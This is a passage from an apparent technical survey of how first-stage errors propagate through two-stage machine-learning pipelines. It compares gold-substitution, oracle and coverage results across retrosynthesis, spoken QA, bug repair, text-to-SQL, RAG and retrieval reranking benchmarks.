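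To find out when the first stage stops being useful, the researchers trained the same network with a standard atom order that ignores the reaction centre. This unguided version needs no first stage and reaches 49.3% on USPTO-Full and roughly 50% on USPTO-50k. On both datasets, the guided version matches it when about 35–40% of the centre atoms are correct, and does worse below that. With 10% correct on USPTO-Full, the guided version is almost 19 points behind, because it makes its changes near the start of the atom list even when the wrong atom is there.

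In the same comparison, the largest RetroDiT scores 51.2% on USPTO-Full with predicted centres, 50.4% with no first stage and 63.4% with true centres, so the actual first stage adds about one point out of a possible thirteen. The unguided network is slightly ahead when the measure is whether the recorded reactants appear among the system's ten most frequent answers. The smallest network, which has more to gain from help, improves by four points with predicted centres. The paper's explanation is that larger networks may fit the true centres seen in training too closely and so lose more accuracy when a centre is wrong.

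### Real mistakes cost more than random ones

The predictor for USPTO-50k is 82% accurate, and the pipeline using it reached a top-1 accuracy of 60.3%. With a predictor simulated by random corruption to be 80% accurate, the pipeline reached 68.0%. On the curve of simulated results, 60.3% corresponds to a predictor that is right about 56% of the time. On USPTO-Full, a real predictor with 63% accuracy did about as well as a simulated one with 46%.

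The paper attributes the gap to the number of centre atoms, which only the simulation gets exactly right. The real predictor always returns the same number, so the system uses runs on surplus atoms or misses some of the right ones. Two other causes seem plausible. Random corruption affects easy and hard molecules equally, while a trained predictor probably fails more on molecules that are also hard for RetroDiT. Its wrong atoms are also plausible, which may lead many runs to the same wrong answer. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a curve made with random errors overestimates how well the pipeline tolerates real ones.

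Speech researchers can avoid this problem by corrupting the audio instead of the transcript, so that the recogniser makes its own mistakes. Jung and Choi converted 1,500 written Korean questions to synthetic speech and mixed in background noise at seven levels. Whisper transcribed each version, and four language models answered from the transcript plus a written passage that stayed correct throughout. Noise raised the character error rate (the word error rate, but counted in characters) from 3% with no noise to 50% at the worst level.

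| Language model | F1, true text | F1, no noise | F1, noise as loud as speech (11% character errors) | F1, noise at ten times the power (50% character errors) | Share of true-text F1 kept at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 63% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.623 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 67% |

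In quiet conditions the recogniser barely lowers scores, so a reranker has almost nothing to recover. In heavy noise all four models lose roughly a third of their score. The two largest models answer better than the others at every noise level, but they don't keep a clearly larger share of the score they get with the true text. Jung and Choi conclude that the recogniser loses information that a stronger second stage can't restore. In a further test that supports this, they added a sentence to the prompt warning that the transcript might contain errors and asking the model to infer what the user meant. The added sentence changed the average F1 of the two largest models by less than 0.006 and lowered SOLAR's by 0.037.

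An average error rate can also hide how much a small mistake matters. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the reference exactly for 53% of these transcripts, compared with 73% when it was given the correct text of all the questions. Many Korean words of Chinese origin combine one-syllable parts, each written as one character, so one wrong character can change the subject of a question. The comparison is rough because the questions with these errors may themselves be harder.

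Synthetic speech in one voice is easier to recognise than real speech, and a passage that contains the answer makes it easier to recover from recognition errors. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case with 2,001 spoken Telugu quiz questions from YouTube videos and no passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions and graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.63 with the correct text of the questions, 3.40 with transcripts from a recogniser that got 30% of words wrong, and 3.09 with transcripts from one that got 35% wrong.

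With the better recogniser, the grade was unchanged on 83.3% of the questions, lower on 11.9% and higher on 4.8%. So most transcripts with errors did no harm, but some changed the question completely. For example, a question about what causes ringworm was transcribed as whether "Samar" is caused by hunting, and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". The 4.8% that improved may partly reflect chance, since a language model's answers and their grades can both vary between runs. The better recogniser also had an advantage, because annotators produced the benchmark's reference text by checking that recogniser's transcripts against the audio.

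Akkiraju and colleagues then added a third stage, which translated the Telugu into English before Gemini answered. With two machine translators, the answers were graded 2.74 and 3.05 when the true text was translated, and 2.44 to 2.80 when the recognisers' transcripts were. Translation lowered Gemini's grades more than the better recogniser's errors had.

### Bug repair with the true location

In bug repair, the developers' own fix shows which lines had to change. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used these true locations to test three repair systems, Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair, on 300 bug reports from Python projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Each system finds relevant code, builds a prompt and writes a patch. The researchers put the true files and line numbers, without the new code, at the front of what each system had found, then let it build its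 prompt as usual. A patch succeeds if it passes the benchmark's tests.

| System | Success, own location | Success, true location | Bugs gained | Bugs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 28.0% | 40.3% | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 29.3% | 43.0% | 54 | 13 |
| ExpeRepair | 32.7% | 39.0% | 43 | 24 |

Giving the systems the true bug location raises their fix rate by 6 to 14 points, but every system still fails on more than half of the bugs. These results used DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024. Newer models fix many more bugs of this kind, so the absolute rates are out of date. Results were similar with GPT-4.1 on the two systems that Zhao and colleagues tried with it.

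These runs test the accuracy formula. In ordinary runs, Agentless fixed 38.1% of the bugs for which its own search had found at least some of the right lines, and 1.2% of the others. If the first rate held for every bug, Agentless would fix 38.1% of all bugs when given the true location, and it actually fixed 40.3%. The same calculation gives 45.5% for KGCompass, which fixed 43.0%, and 34.8% for ExpeRepair, which fixed 39.0%. The bugs on which localization failed were therefore not much harder for the second stage than the rest, and ordinary runs predicted the fix rate with the true location to within about four points.

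The bugs lost are harder to explain. The system had already found some of the right lines by itself for all the bugs that Agentless and ExpeRepair lost, and for 9 of the 13 that KGCompass lost. The substitution gave the second stage little new information but did change its prompt. Some bugs would probably also be lost between two runs of an unchanged system, but the study doesn't compare two such runs.

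How the location is presented to the second stage matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues gave KGCompass, ExpeRepair and Agentless the same repair instructions and compared runs with and without the true location. Adding the location raised KGCompass from 17.0% to 50.3% and ExpeRepair from 40.3% to 51.3%, but Agentless only from 35.7% to 37.0%. When they also wrote the location into the prompt in the same way for all three, each system reached 51.0%. For Agentless, the change in presentation added 14 points, while the location alone had added 1.3. A small gain from gold substitution can therefore mean that the second stage receives the right information in a form it uses badly.

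Zhao and colleagues also sampled ten patches per bug with the true location supplied, and counted a success if any of them passed. This oracle selection from the second stage's candidates gave success rates of 51.0% for Agentless, 56.3% for KGCompass and 48.7% for ExpeRepair, 10 to 13 points higher than with a single patch.

The ten patches for each bug had little variety, averaging fewer than two distinct kinds. When a language model reordered Agentless's ten patches without the tests, the first five included a working one for 46.3% of the bugs, practically the same as for the first five generated. Even when all three systems had ten tries and the true location, 101 of the 300 bugs remained unsolved.

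### Correcting the location one level at a time

Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *RGFL*, tested a system that extends Agentless by having a language model explain what each candidate file or function does before ranking them. The system fixed 291 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set. For the 209 failures, they corrected the file, the function or class, and the lines in turn, supplying the true location wherever the system had gone wrong and rerunning the remaining steps.

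| What they corrected | Failures with a mistake at the last level named | Fixed after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| File | 28 | 14 (50%) |
| File, and function or class | 111 | 29 (26%) |
| File, function or class, and lines | 175 | 33 (19%) |

Wrong lines were the most common mistake, and correcting them helped the least. The corrections fixed at most 76 of the 209 bugs (fewer if any bug is counted twice among the successes), so at least 133 stayed broken. In 21 of the failures, the system had found the right place at every level and still wrote a bad patch.

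Sepidband and colleagues reran only the failures, so unlike Zhao and colleagues, they could observe gains but not losses. Some of the gains may also come simply from having a second try.

Their own improvement to localization gives a more realistic estimate of how much first-stage gains raise final accuracy. It increased the share of bugs localized to exactly the right functions and classes from 36% to 69%, and the share of bugs fixed from 51.6% to 58.2%, or about one point of final accuracy for every five points of first-stage accuracy.

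Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, instead measured how much harm a poor first stage does. They took 100 Java bugs, each fixable by changing one function. With perfect localization, the prompt contained only the faulty function. With automatic localization, it contained the three functions that the tool FLACOCO ranked as most suspicious after comparing the code run by failing and passing tests.

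| Language model | Bugs fixed by one patch, perfect localization | Bugs fixed by one patch, automatic localization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 3.6% |

FLACOCO's three functions included the faulty one for only 28 of the 100 bugs. The models produced passing patches for just one of the other 72, which Campos and colleagues attributed to weak tests. Here a₀ is practically zero because the prompt asked for a corrected version of one of the functions shown, and the models couldn't look at any others. Repair agents that search the code themselves don't have this limitation. Success also fell by about 5.5 points on average on the 28 bugs where the faulty function was present. With three functions in the prompt, the language model has to work out which one is faulty, so it in effect acts as the reranker, and it sometimes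 chooses the wrong one.

All these rates are low partly because the prompts left out the failing tests. When Campos and colleagues added the tests and their error messages to the prompt that contained the faulty function, o3-mini's rate rose from 15.0% to 48.5%.

### Hints that are wrong or too narrow

More precise guidance doesn't always help, even when it is correct. Campos and colleagues marked the faulty lines with the comment "TODO: Fix here:". All six models they tested improved on the Java bugs, but four got worse on the PHP bugs, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling from 21.1% to 14.4%.

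Sepidband and colleagues found something similar in 70 bugs where the system had identified the right file but the wrong function or class, and still failed when given the right one. When they gave it only the correct file, it fixed nine. One fix required a new method with an optional parameter called `alias`. With the whole file, the model followed the pattern of the surrounding methods and included the parameter. With only the correct functions and classes marked, it left the parameter out. Nine of 70 is a small number and may include bugs that another attempt would have fixed anyway, but the example shows how a correct location can narrow the model's attention too much.

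Wrong evidence can do far more damage. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the true location in Agentless's prompt and added material that the other two systems had gathered about the same bug. The share of bugs fixed by at least one of ten patches rose from 51.0% to 60.0%. When they replaced this material with the same kind and length of material about a different bug in the same project, the share fell to 21.0%. It was 50.0% with meaningless filler of equal length, so prompt length can't explain the drop. As with random reaction centres, misleading guidance was much worse than none, even with the correct location in the same prompt. Smaller amounts of wrong material lowered the share by only two to four points.

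### What a gold-substitution gain can mean

A true intermediate output can give away part of the answer. Chemists can often make a molecule in more than one way, but the benchmark accepts only the reaction in the patent record, and the true reaction centre shows which one that was. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* also reports a more lenient measure, which uses a separate model to predict what the proposed reactants would produce. By that measure, the top answer yields the target molecule 90.3% of the time with predicted centres and 92.6% with true ones, a gain of about two points, compared with ten for exact matches. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from revealing which valid reaction is in the patent record, although the checking model can also be wrong. The location of a developer's fix leaks information in a similar way, since a bug may have valid fixes in several places.

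The second stage may also do unusually well on true first-stage output because it was trained on it. *gTBLS* (Sundar, Richardson and Heck, 2024), an older text-to-table system, follows this usual practice. It writes the headers of a table and then fills each cell by answering a question such as "What is the number of Wins for Suns?" The second stage was trained on true headers, but in use it receives the greedy output of the first. The accuracy of those headers ranged from about 75% on varied Wikipedia tables to over 99% on restaurant descriptions, and some of the "wrong" ones were synonyms, such as "awarding body" for "awarding organization". Gold substitution restores the wording that the second stage saw in training, so some of the gain comes from familiar wording. RetroDiT was also trained only on true centres, so it benefits in the same way.

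A flawed English translation can also be a better input than the correct original text when the model is weak in the original language. In Akkiraju and colleagues' study, the small model Gemma-3-4B, which is weak in Telugu, scored 1.43 on the true Telugu questions. It scored up to 1.79 on questions that a recogniser had transcribed and a second model had translated into English, even though both made errors.

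A different second stage can also beat the gold-substitution result. Jung and Choi tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes the audio directly and has a language component closely related to Qwen2.5-7B. On speech without noise it scored an F1 of 0.850, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.819 when given the true text. Its advantage must therefore come partly from something other than avoiding transcription errors.

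Even with the same second stage, replacing the first stage's output with the correct answer doesn't always give the best result on each input. Agentless fixed 121 bugs when given the true location, and another 9 only when it used the location it had predicted, for a total of 130.

Campos and colleagues' results show that a reranker may recover only a small part of the gain from gold substitution. When given the faulty function, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 19.0% of the Java bugs, about 16 points more than with automatic localization. But FLACOCO's three candidate functions included the faulty one for only 28% of bugs, which limits even a perfect reranker. If those bugs are typical, the pipeline with a perfect reranker would fix about 0.28 × 19.0, or 5.3%, of the bugs, a gain of two and a half points. Recovering the rest would require a first stage that finds the faulty function more often.

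## Failures in ordinary runs, sorted by which stage went wrong

The easiest way to study error propagation is to run the pipeline unmodified on a benchmark, use the answer key to mark the first stage's output as right or wrong on each input, and compare how often the final output is right in the two groups. These success rates are a₁ and a₀ from the accuracy formula, and the mistakes are ones the first stage really makes. But the inputs aren't assigned to the groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways besides the first-stage mistake.

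### Text-to-SQL with something missing

Hou and colleagues sorted runs this way for text-to-SQL systems on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large databases. Its development set has 1,534 questions, each with one gold query. They counted a selection as complete if it contained every table and column in the gold query. All the systems below ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the rates are for the first query each one wrote. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many questions fall in each group, and the second and last columns come from those counts.

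| System | Questions with something missing | Correct, selection complete | Correct, something missing | Share of all failures that followed an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-SQL | 85 (6%) | 60.7% | 25.9% | 10% |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 122 (8%) | 67.6% | 48.4% | 12% |
| C3-SQL | 245 (16%) | 42.5% | 15.1% | 22% |
| RSL-SQL | 313 (20%) | 62.6% | 45.0% | 27% |
| TA-SQL | 388 (25%) | 66.1% | 41.0% | 37% |
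| DIN-SQL | 491 (32%) | 69.2% | 39.1% | 48% |
| CHESS | 556 (36%) | 68.5% | 44.4% | 50% |

Every system does 17 to 35 points worse when its list omits something the gold query needs. The overall effect depends on how often this happens. MAC-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL rarely omit anything because they pass on long lists, in which only about one column in six belongs to the gold query. About nine in ten of their failures have some other cause. The other causes Hou and colleagues mention are wrong joins, misplaced filters and wrong aggregations. DIN-SQL and CHESS pass on short lists, and about half of their failures follow an omission.

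Most of these failures raise no error. DIN-SQL failed on 299 questions after an omission, but only 75 of its queries across the whole benchmark failed to run. At least 224 of the 299 therefore ran and returned a wrong result, and a check that only tests whether a query runs would accept them.

When the first stage omits a needed column, the second stage still writes a correct query surprisingly often for a task that *DeepEye-SQL* calls nearly impossible. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2025) examines such cases on the older benchmark Spider and three harder variants of it. The first stage of its pipeline gives each column a probability of being needed and keeps those above a threshold. It missed a needed column on only 2% to 9% of questions, and 16% to 39% of the queries written for those questions were correct. The groups are small, from 24 to 55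 questions.

Some of these rescues came from the language model's general knowledge. If the model knows a city's airport code, for example, it doesn't need the table that links codes to cities. In many others, a wrong query happened to return the same result as the right one. Correct guesses of a column name were rare.

Rescues on BIRD can also come from columns that hold the same values. One question asks which school in Contra Costa has the most test takers, and four columns could reasonably identify a school. A selection that uses a different column from the one in the gold query counts as incomplete, but the final result is still correct if the two columns hold the same names.

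### Twenty queries from one selection

Several of these systems write many queries from the same selection, so Hou and colleagues also measured the coverage of the first k queries. The results for OpenSearch-SQL follow.

| | Selection complete | Something missing |
|---|---|---|
| First query correct | 67.6% | 48.4% |
| At least one of 5 correct | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| At least one of 20 correct | 73.2% | 54.9% |
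| Query finally returned is correct | 69.5% | 53.3% |

Generating twenty queries instead of one raises both groups by about six points and leaves an 18-point gap between them. In the second group, where the extra queries all start from the same incomplete selection, they recover 8 of the 122 questions. C3-SQL shows the same pattern, rising from 42.5% to 46.9% with a complete selection and from 15.1% to 18.8% without one.

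Even with a complete selection, OpenSearch-SQL writes no correct query among its 20 candidates for more than a quarter of the questions. It also fails to pick many of the correct queries it does write. With complete selections, its final answers are less accurate than they would be if it always picked the best of five candidates, and they achieve only a third of the gain possible with 20.

The final answers come from a revision step, in which the system repairs queries, chooses among them, or does both, and this step can also break correct queries. A CHESS variant without column selection writes 20 queries and compares them using unit tests. On BIRD, its revision step corrected 15% of the queries that ran but gave a wrong result and 48% of those that failed to run, but it broke 9% of the correct ones. Correct queries were the largest group, so the step lost 5.5 points while gaining 6.9, and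 accuracy rose from 62.9% to 64.3%. RSL-SQL's revision step corrected only 5% and 18% of the same two kinds of error, but it broke no correct queries and gained 2.9 points. Revision improves accuracy only when it corrects more queries than it breaks, which is the break-even rule that Reitich derived for any added model call.

Revision can make results worse on unfamiliar data. On ScienceBenchmark, which has 299 questions about three specialised databases, a system called GSR broke half of its correct queries when revising them, and its score fell from 40.5% to 30.4%.

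Hou and colleagues argue that revision rarely recovers from an incomplete selection because it can't bring back columns that the first stage never selected. That is mostly right, but revision did raise MAC-SQL's correct answers in the incomplete group from 22 to 28 out of 85, and CHESS's from 247 to 276 out of 556.

### Failures after a correct first stage

The pipeline that finds objects in dashboard images failed on 174 of 414 questions, each asking for one object (an image can have several questions). In 24 of these failures, the first stage had drawn its box around the wrong region. In the other 150, the box was correct by the benchmark's measure. The first stage drew 38 wrong boxes in total, but the second stage still succeeded on 14 of them.

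Attributing each failure to its earliest mistake would assign 24 failures to the first stage and 150 to the second. *Show Me the Answer* checks this attribution by also running the second stage on the true chart for every question.

| Failed questions | Second stage succeeds on the true chart | Second stage fails on the true chart too |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage box wrong (24) | 15 | 9 |
| First-stage box right (150) | 15 | 135 |

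Nine of the failures that began with a wrong box would have happened anyway, and 15 that look like second-stage failures disappear when the second stage gets the true chart. A perfect first stage would therefore fix 30 of the 174 failures, or 17%. It would also cause 18 new failures, on questions where the pipeline succeeds with its own box but fails with the true chart. The net gain is 12 questions, which raises accuracy from 58.0% to 60.9%, close to the 60% that the accuracy formula predicts from ordinary runs.

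Bug repair failures are also unevenly split between the stages. *BLAgent* ranks the files in a project by how likely they are to contain a reported bug. When it replaced the file search in Agentless, running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the number of bugs fixed rose from 96 to 115 out of 300. Without the tests that help choose a patch, the number rose from 83 to 102. Better file selection also cut the number of runs that ended with no usable patch from 38 to 14.

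Agentless received the three top-ranked files, and in the localization tests these included the right one for 92% of bugs, or about 277. If the ranking did equally well here, at least 162 of the 185 unfixed bugs failed even though Agentless had the right file. The paper points to finding the right lines and writing the patch as the remaining limits.

These labels also vary from run to run. The 115 fixes came from the best of three runs, and the three runs together fixed 136 different bugs. So some bugs that look like second-stage failures in one run are fixed in another, with the same files.

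### Blame in a longer pipeline

Sorting failures by stage gets harder as stages are added. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from passages that the system finds in a collection of documents. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a four-stage pipeline that cuts the documents into passages, retrieves some of them, reranks those and generates an answer from the best.

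The researchers examined wrong answers by hand and attributed each one to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. When the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the retriever missed the passage with the answer. The researchers attributed this error to the earlier step of splitting the text into passages, because the passage said only "the country" and the name was in the passage before it.

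Other failures could be assigned to either stage. When asked which stock exchange a certain company was listed on, the system answered New York, although no document gave the answer. Leung and colleagues use this as an example of a reranking error, since the reranker had passed along irrelevant passages that mentioned New York. But the language model should have declined to answer, so this could just as plausibly be classed as a generation error.

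They also built an automatic classifier that works mostly backwards through the pipeline. If the generator received enough of the relevant passages, the classifier attributes the error to the generator. Otherwise it checks the reranker, and then decides between retrieval and cutting. On 377 wrong answers, its label matched the human label 57.8% of the time. It attributed 122 errors to the generator, while the annotators attributed only 93. They had labeled 40 of those 122 as retrieval errors. One possible reason is that the generator can receive most of the relevant passages and still lack the one that mattered. The researchers assigned the human labels themselves, using categories they had designed.

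Rough labels can still be useful. Of 832 wrong answers to English questions, the classifier attributed 560 to the three early stages. Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages through the pipeline, and the number of wrong answers fell to 534. Errors attributed to the early stages fell by 314 and those attributed to the generator rose by 16, so few of the repaired questions seem to have failed again at the generator. However, the diagnosis and the test used the same questions, and the splitting method and the number of passages changed at the same time.

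### When hard inputs defeat both stages

A gap between the groups can appear even if the first stage's mistakes do no harm. Suppose 70% of questions are clear and 30% are ambiguous. The first stage is right on 95% of the clear ones and 40% of the ambiguous ones. The second stage succeeds on 80% and 30% respectively, whatever the first stage gives it. Among questions where the first stage was right, the final accuracy is

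(0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.72

and among the others it is about 0.38. That is almost exactly the pattern of DIN-SQL, with 69% and 39%, and in this example correcting the first stage would gain nothing. DIN-SQL's real gap surely has some causal part, but the breakdown alone can't show how large it is.

A comparison between systems suggests that the first stage is more likely to miss something on harder questions. When the selection is complete, DIN-SQL answers 69.2% of questions correctly and MAC-SQL 60.7%, although their overall accuracies are within a point of each other. DIN-SQL's figure excludes the third of questions on which it missed something, which are probably harder than average, while MAC-SQL's excludes only 6%. DIN-SQL's shorter lists may also help its second stage, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

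One remedy is to compare questions of similar difficulty. Glass and colleagues grouped Spider questions by the complexity of the gold query and by the quality of the column selection, using a score that penalises both missing and surplus columns. Final accuracy was 76.5% when the score was below 80% and 88.2% when it was at least 90%. Within each level of difficulty the gap remained:

| Difficulty | Selection score below 80% | Selection score 90% or more |
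|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| Medium | 73.4% | 90.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 78.2% |

On easy questions in one variant of Spider, however, the order was reversed: 92.5% for poor selections and 78.7% for good ones. The difficulty levels also measure only how complicated the query is, so a short question with an ambiguous word counts as easy even though both stages can fail on it.

Faulty answer keys have the same effect as hard questions. Hou and colleagues found 278 BIRD questions that none of the ten systems they tested could solve, and when people checked these, a considerable fraction had wrong gold queries. One question asks for the foreign name of a playing card, but its gold query returns the card's ordinary name from another table. A first stage that selects the foreign name and leaves out the ordinary one counts as incomplete, and the correct final query counts as wrong. The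 breakdown then attributes the failure to the first stage, although neither stage made a mistake.

Replacing the first stage's output can test how much of the gap is causal. If difficulty explained much of it, a perfect first stage should raise accuracy by less than the gap suggests. For TA-SQL, the gap in ordinary runs suggests that accuracy would rise from 59.7% to 66.1%, the rate for complete selections. When Hou and colleagues supplied the gold tables and columns, it rose to 69.1%.

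The likely reason is that the gold selection also removes surplus columns and shows which of several plausible columns the answer key uses. Glass and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the variant of Spider that rewords questions with synonyms, their first stage missed a column on 5.3% of questions, but gold columns raised accuracy by 7.6 to 9.2 points over their two trained versions, so supplying missing columns can't account for the whole gain. A cleaner test would add only the missing columns and leave the surplus ones in place.

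The dashboard pipeline allows a more direct check because its second stage received the true chart for every question. The second stage succeeded on 27 of the 38 questions where the first stage had failed (71%) and on 225 of the other 376 (60%). So the questions the first stage failed on were no harder for the second, and on them the wrong boxes did more harm than the gap between the groups in ordinary runs suggests. With only 38 questions in the first group, the difference between 71% and 60% could easily be chance. In bug repair, the earlier experiments gave mixed results. Ordinary runs of Agentless predicted the effect of true locations fairly well, but when Sepidband and colleagues corrected first-stage failures, most of the bugs stayed unfixed.

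### Outputs that pass their own test

The 15 dashboard failures with a "right" box and a capable second stage come from how the benchmark scores boxes. It divides the area the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts the predicted box as right if the result is above 0.5. Suppose a question asks for the last bar in a bar chart, and the first stage's box covers only the left 60% of the chart. The box scores 0.6 and passes, but the second stage receives an image without that bar. A box that contains the whole chart but is slightly more than twice its size scores just under 0.5 and fails, even though it includes everything the second stage needs, as in most of the 14 rescues. *Show Me the Answer* suggests adding a margin around the box or checking directly whether it covers the target.

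Column selection has the same problem. Researchers often summarise it with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of selected columns that are needed) and recall (the share of needed columns that are selected):

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and larger values give more weight to recall. The question about Amy Firth's hometown needs seven columns. Suppose one selection lacks only `member.zip`, and another has all seven plus seven irrelevant ones.

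| Selection | Precision | Recall | F₁ | F₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the seven, nothing else | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| All seven, plus seven irrelevant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

F₁ gives a much higher score to the selection that can't join the two tables unless the second stage guesses a name. Glass and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by varying the threshold for keeping a column and generating queries at each setting. Across four versions of Spider, the rank correlation between F₁ and final accuracy averaged −0.62, so thresholds with higher F₁ tended to produce less accurate queries. For F₆, the correlation averaged 0.91.

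The choice of score also affects reranking. A reranker trained to pick the selection with the highest F₁ would choose the six-column list for Amy Firth even if a complete list were among its candidates.

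## Measurements of whether the right output is among the candidates

A reranker can choose the complete list of columns for Amy Firth only if the first stage has produced it. To measure coverage, the share of inputs with a right output among the candidates, researchers run the first stage on a benchmark, save k candidates for each input and compare them with the answer key. When the candidates are ranked, one run with a large k also gives the coverage for every smaller k, so researchers can plot coverage against k.

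For long outputs such as transcripts, researchers report the average error rate under oracle selection instead. A search system can return several useful documents for one query, so the usual measure is recall, the share of relevant documents in the top k. Adding candidates to the end of a list can't make any of these figures worse.

As the number of candidates grows, the share of inputs with the right output among them typically rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first few candidates add the right output for inputs on which the model was nearly right, and on most of the remaining inputs the model is far off.

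### Reaction centres and handwritten lines

In *Hierarchical Framework for Retrosynthesis Prediction with Enhanced Reaction Center Localization*, Yun and Lee (2024) measured the share of USPTO-50k molecules for which the recorded reaction centre is among the top k candidates, at several values of k, for their system HierRetro and three older ones.

| System | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
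| HierRetro | 72.5% | 83.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| GraphRetro | 70.8% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| G2Retro | 69.5% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| RetroPrime | 65.6% | 81.3% | 87.7% | 92.0% |

HierRetro's second and third candidates each add about ten points to its top-k accuracy, and the next two add three points together. When its top choice is wrong, the right output is among its five candidates for 82% of molecules. The differences between systems shrink from seven points at top 1 to three at top 5, so a weaker first stage loses less if it passes on a list of candidates.

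HierRetro's second stage completes the reactants correctly 73.8% of the time. If Yun and Lee measured that on true centres, the accuracy formula without rescues gives 0.725 × 0.738, or 53.5%, close to the whole system's 52.3%. With a perfect choice among five centres, the formula gives 70%. This estimate is optimistic, because molecules that need the fourth or fifth candidate may also be harder for the second stage.

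In handwriting recognition, additional candidates also lower the error rate by less and less. Ali, Abdulhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix and Athar*, collected 25 candidate readings for each of 1,500 lines from Arabic manuscripts and picked the reading closest to the true text. The character error rate was 7.86% with one candidate, 6.59% with the best of five, 5.92% with the best of 15 and 5.65% with the best of 25. The first four extra candidates lowered the error rate by 1.27 percentage points, and the last ten lowered it by 0.27.

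Even a perfect choice among 25 readings therefore leaves 72% of the errors. The oracle gap ranged across the five collections from 1.5 points for TariMa, a set of mostly North African manuscripts, to 2.7 points for Agapet, a set of Christian manuscripts from the 13th to 17th centuries. Differences in spelling convention explain little of the gap, since normalising the spelling shrank it by only 15%.

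### Upper and lower bounds for SQL queries

Text-to-SQL researchers often report two curves for a set of finished queries. The upper bound is coverage, the share of questions for which at least one query is right. The lower bound is the share for which every query is right, which is the score of a selector that picks a wrong query whenever there is one.

In *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger*, Dönder, Hommel and colleagues (2025) plotted the upper and lower bounds for one, three, five and seven queries per question. With one query, the bounds are equal. Each extra query may be right or wrong, so the upper bound rises and the lower bound falls as queries are added. The gap between them is the share of questions on which the selector's choice matters.

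*XiYan-SQL* (2025) describes a system with five query generators, each of which writes one query from each of two column selections. At least one of the ten queries is correct on 82.2% of BIRD questions, which is one of the higher upper bounds on that benchmark. The system answers 73.3% of questions correctly, so its selector fails to pick a correct query on at least 8.9% of questions. On about 45% of questions, all the queries return the same result, so the selector has nothing to choose between.

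OpenSearch-SQL writes twenty queries from a single selection of columns. Dönder and colleagues' system also varies the first stage. A language model selects columns from several differently formatted descriptions of the database, and the system then writes some queries from the selected columns, some from whole tables and one from the full database. If one selection lacks `member.zip`, another query can still use it.

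### Documents that a search returns

The closed-list bound applies directly to search systems in which a fast model retrieves a list and a slower model reorders the top of it.

*TRIAD* (Wu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six kinds of request for images, products or concepts, each with 1,000 queries and a pool of 1,000 candidates per query. Its reranker reordered the top 30. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant item ranks above every irrelevant one. Oracle selection moves the relevant items already in the top 30 to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

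| Request | Relevant items in top 30 | Score before reranking | After reranking | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to broader concept | 87% | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.868 |
| Concept to images | 87% | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.877 |
| Clothes, single request | 88% | 0.508 | 0.566 | 0.887 |
| Cars, single request | 66% | 0.230 | 0.327 | 0.663 |
| Clothes, conversation | 89% | 0.454 | 0.516 | 0.894 |
| Cars, conversation | 62% | 0.177 | 0.258 | 0.623 |

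The oracle score is almost the same as the share of relevant items in the top 30, so the candidate list limits the score any reranker can reach. For cars, that limit is about 0.65. Wu and colleagues write that the reranker reaches 41% to 77% of the oracle score, but this includes the score the first step had already achieved. The reranker closes 14% to 30% of the gap between the first step's score and the oracle score.

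Candidate lists have to be much longer to include the right document when the query describes something the document never states. In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever for four such tasks and measured its recall at different list lengths.

| Task | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with the same implied opinion | 15% | 34% | 53% | 63% |
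| Maths problems solved by the same technique | 9% | 41% | 74% | 87% |
| Passages by the same author | 17% | 44% | 66% | 75% |
| A half-remembered exchange in Congress | 21% | 31% | 43% | 51% |

The curves flatten so slowly that the top 1,000 documents contain up to twice as many relevant ones as the top 100. A thousand documents is also a large part of some collections. The authorship task has 10,389 passages, so a random list of 1,000 would have an expected recall of nearly 10%.

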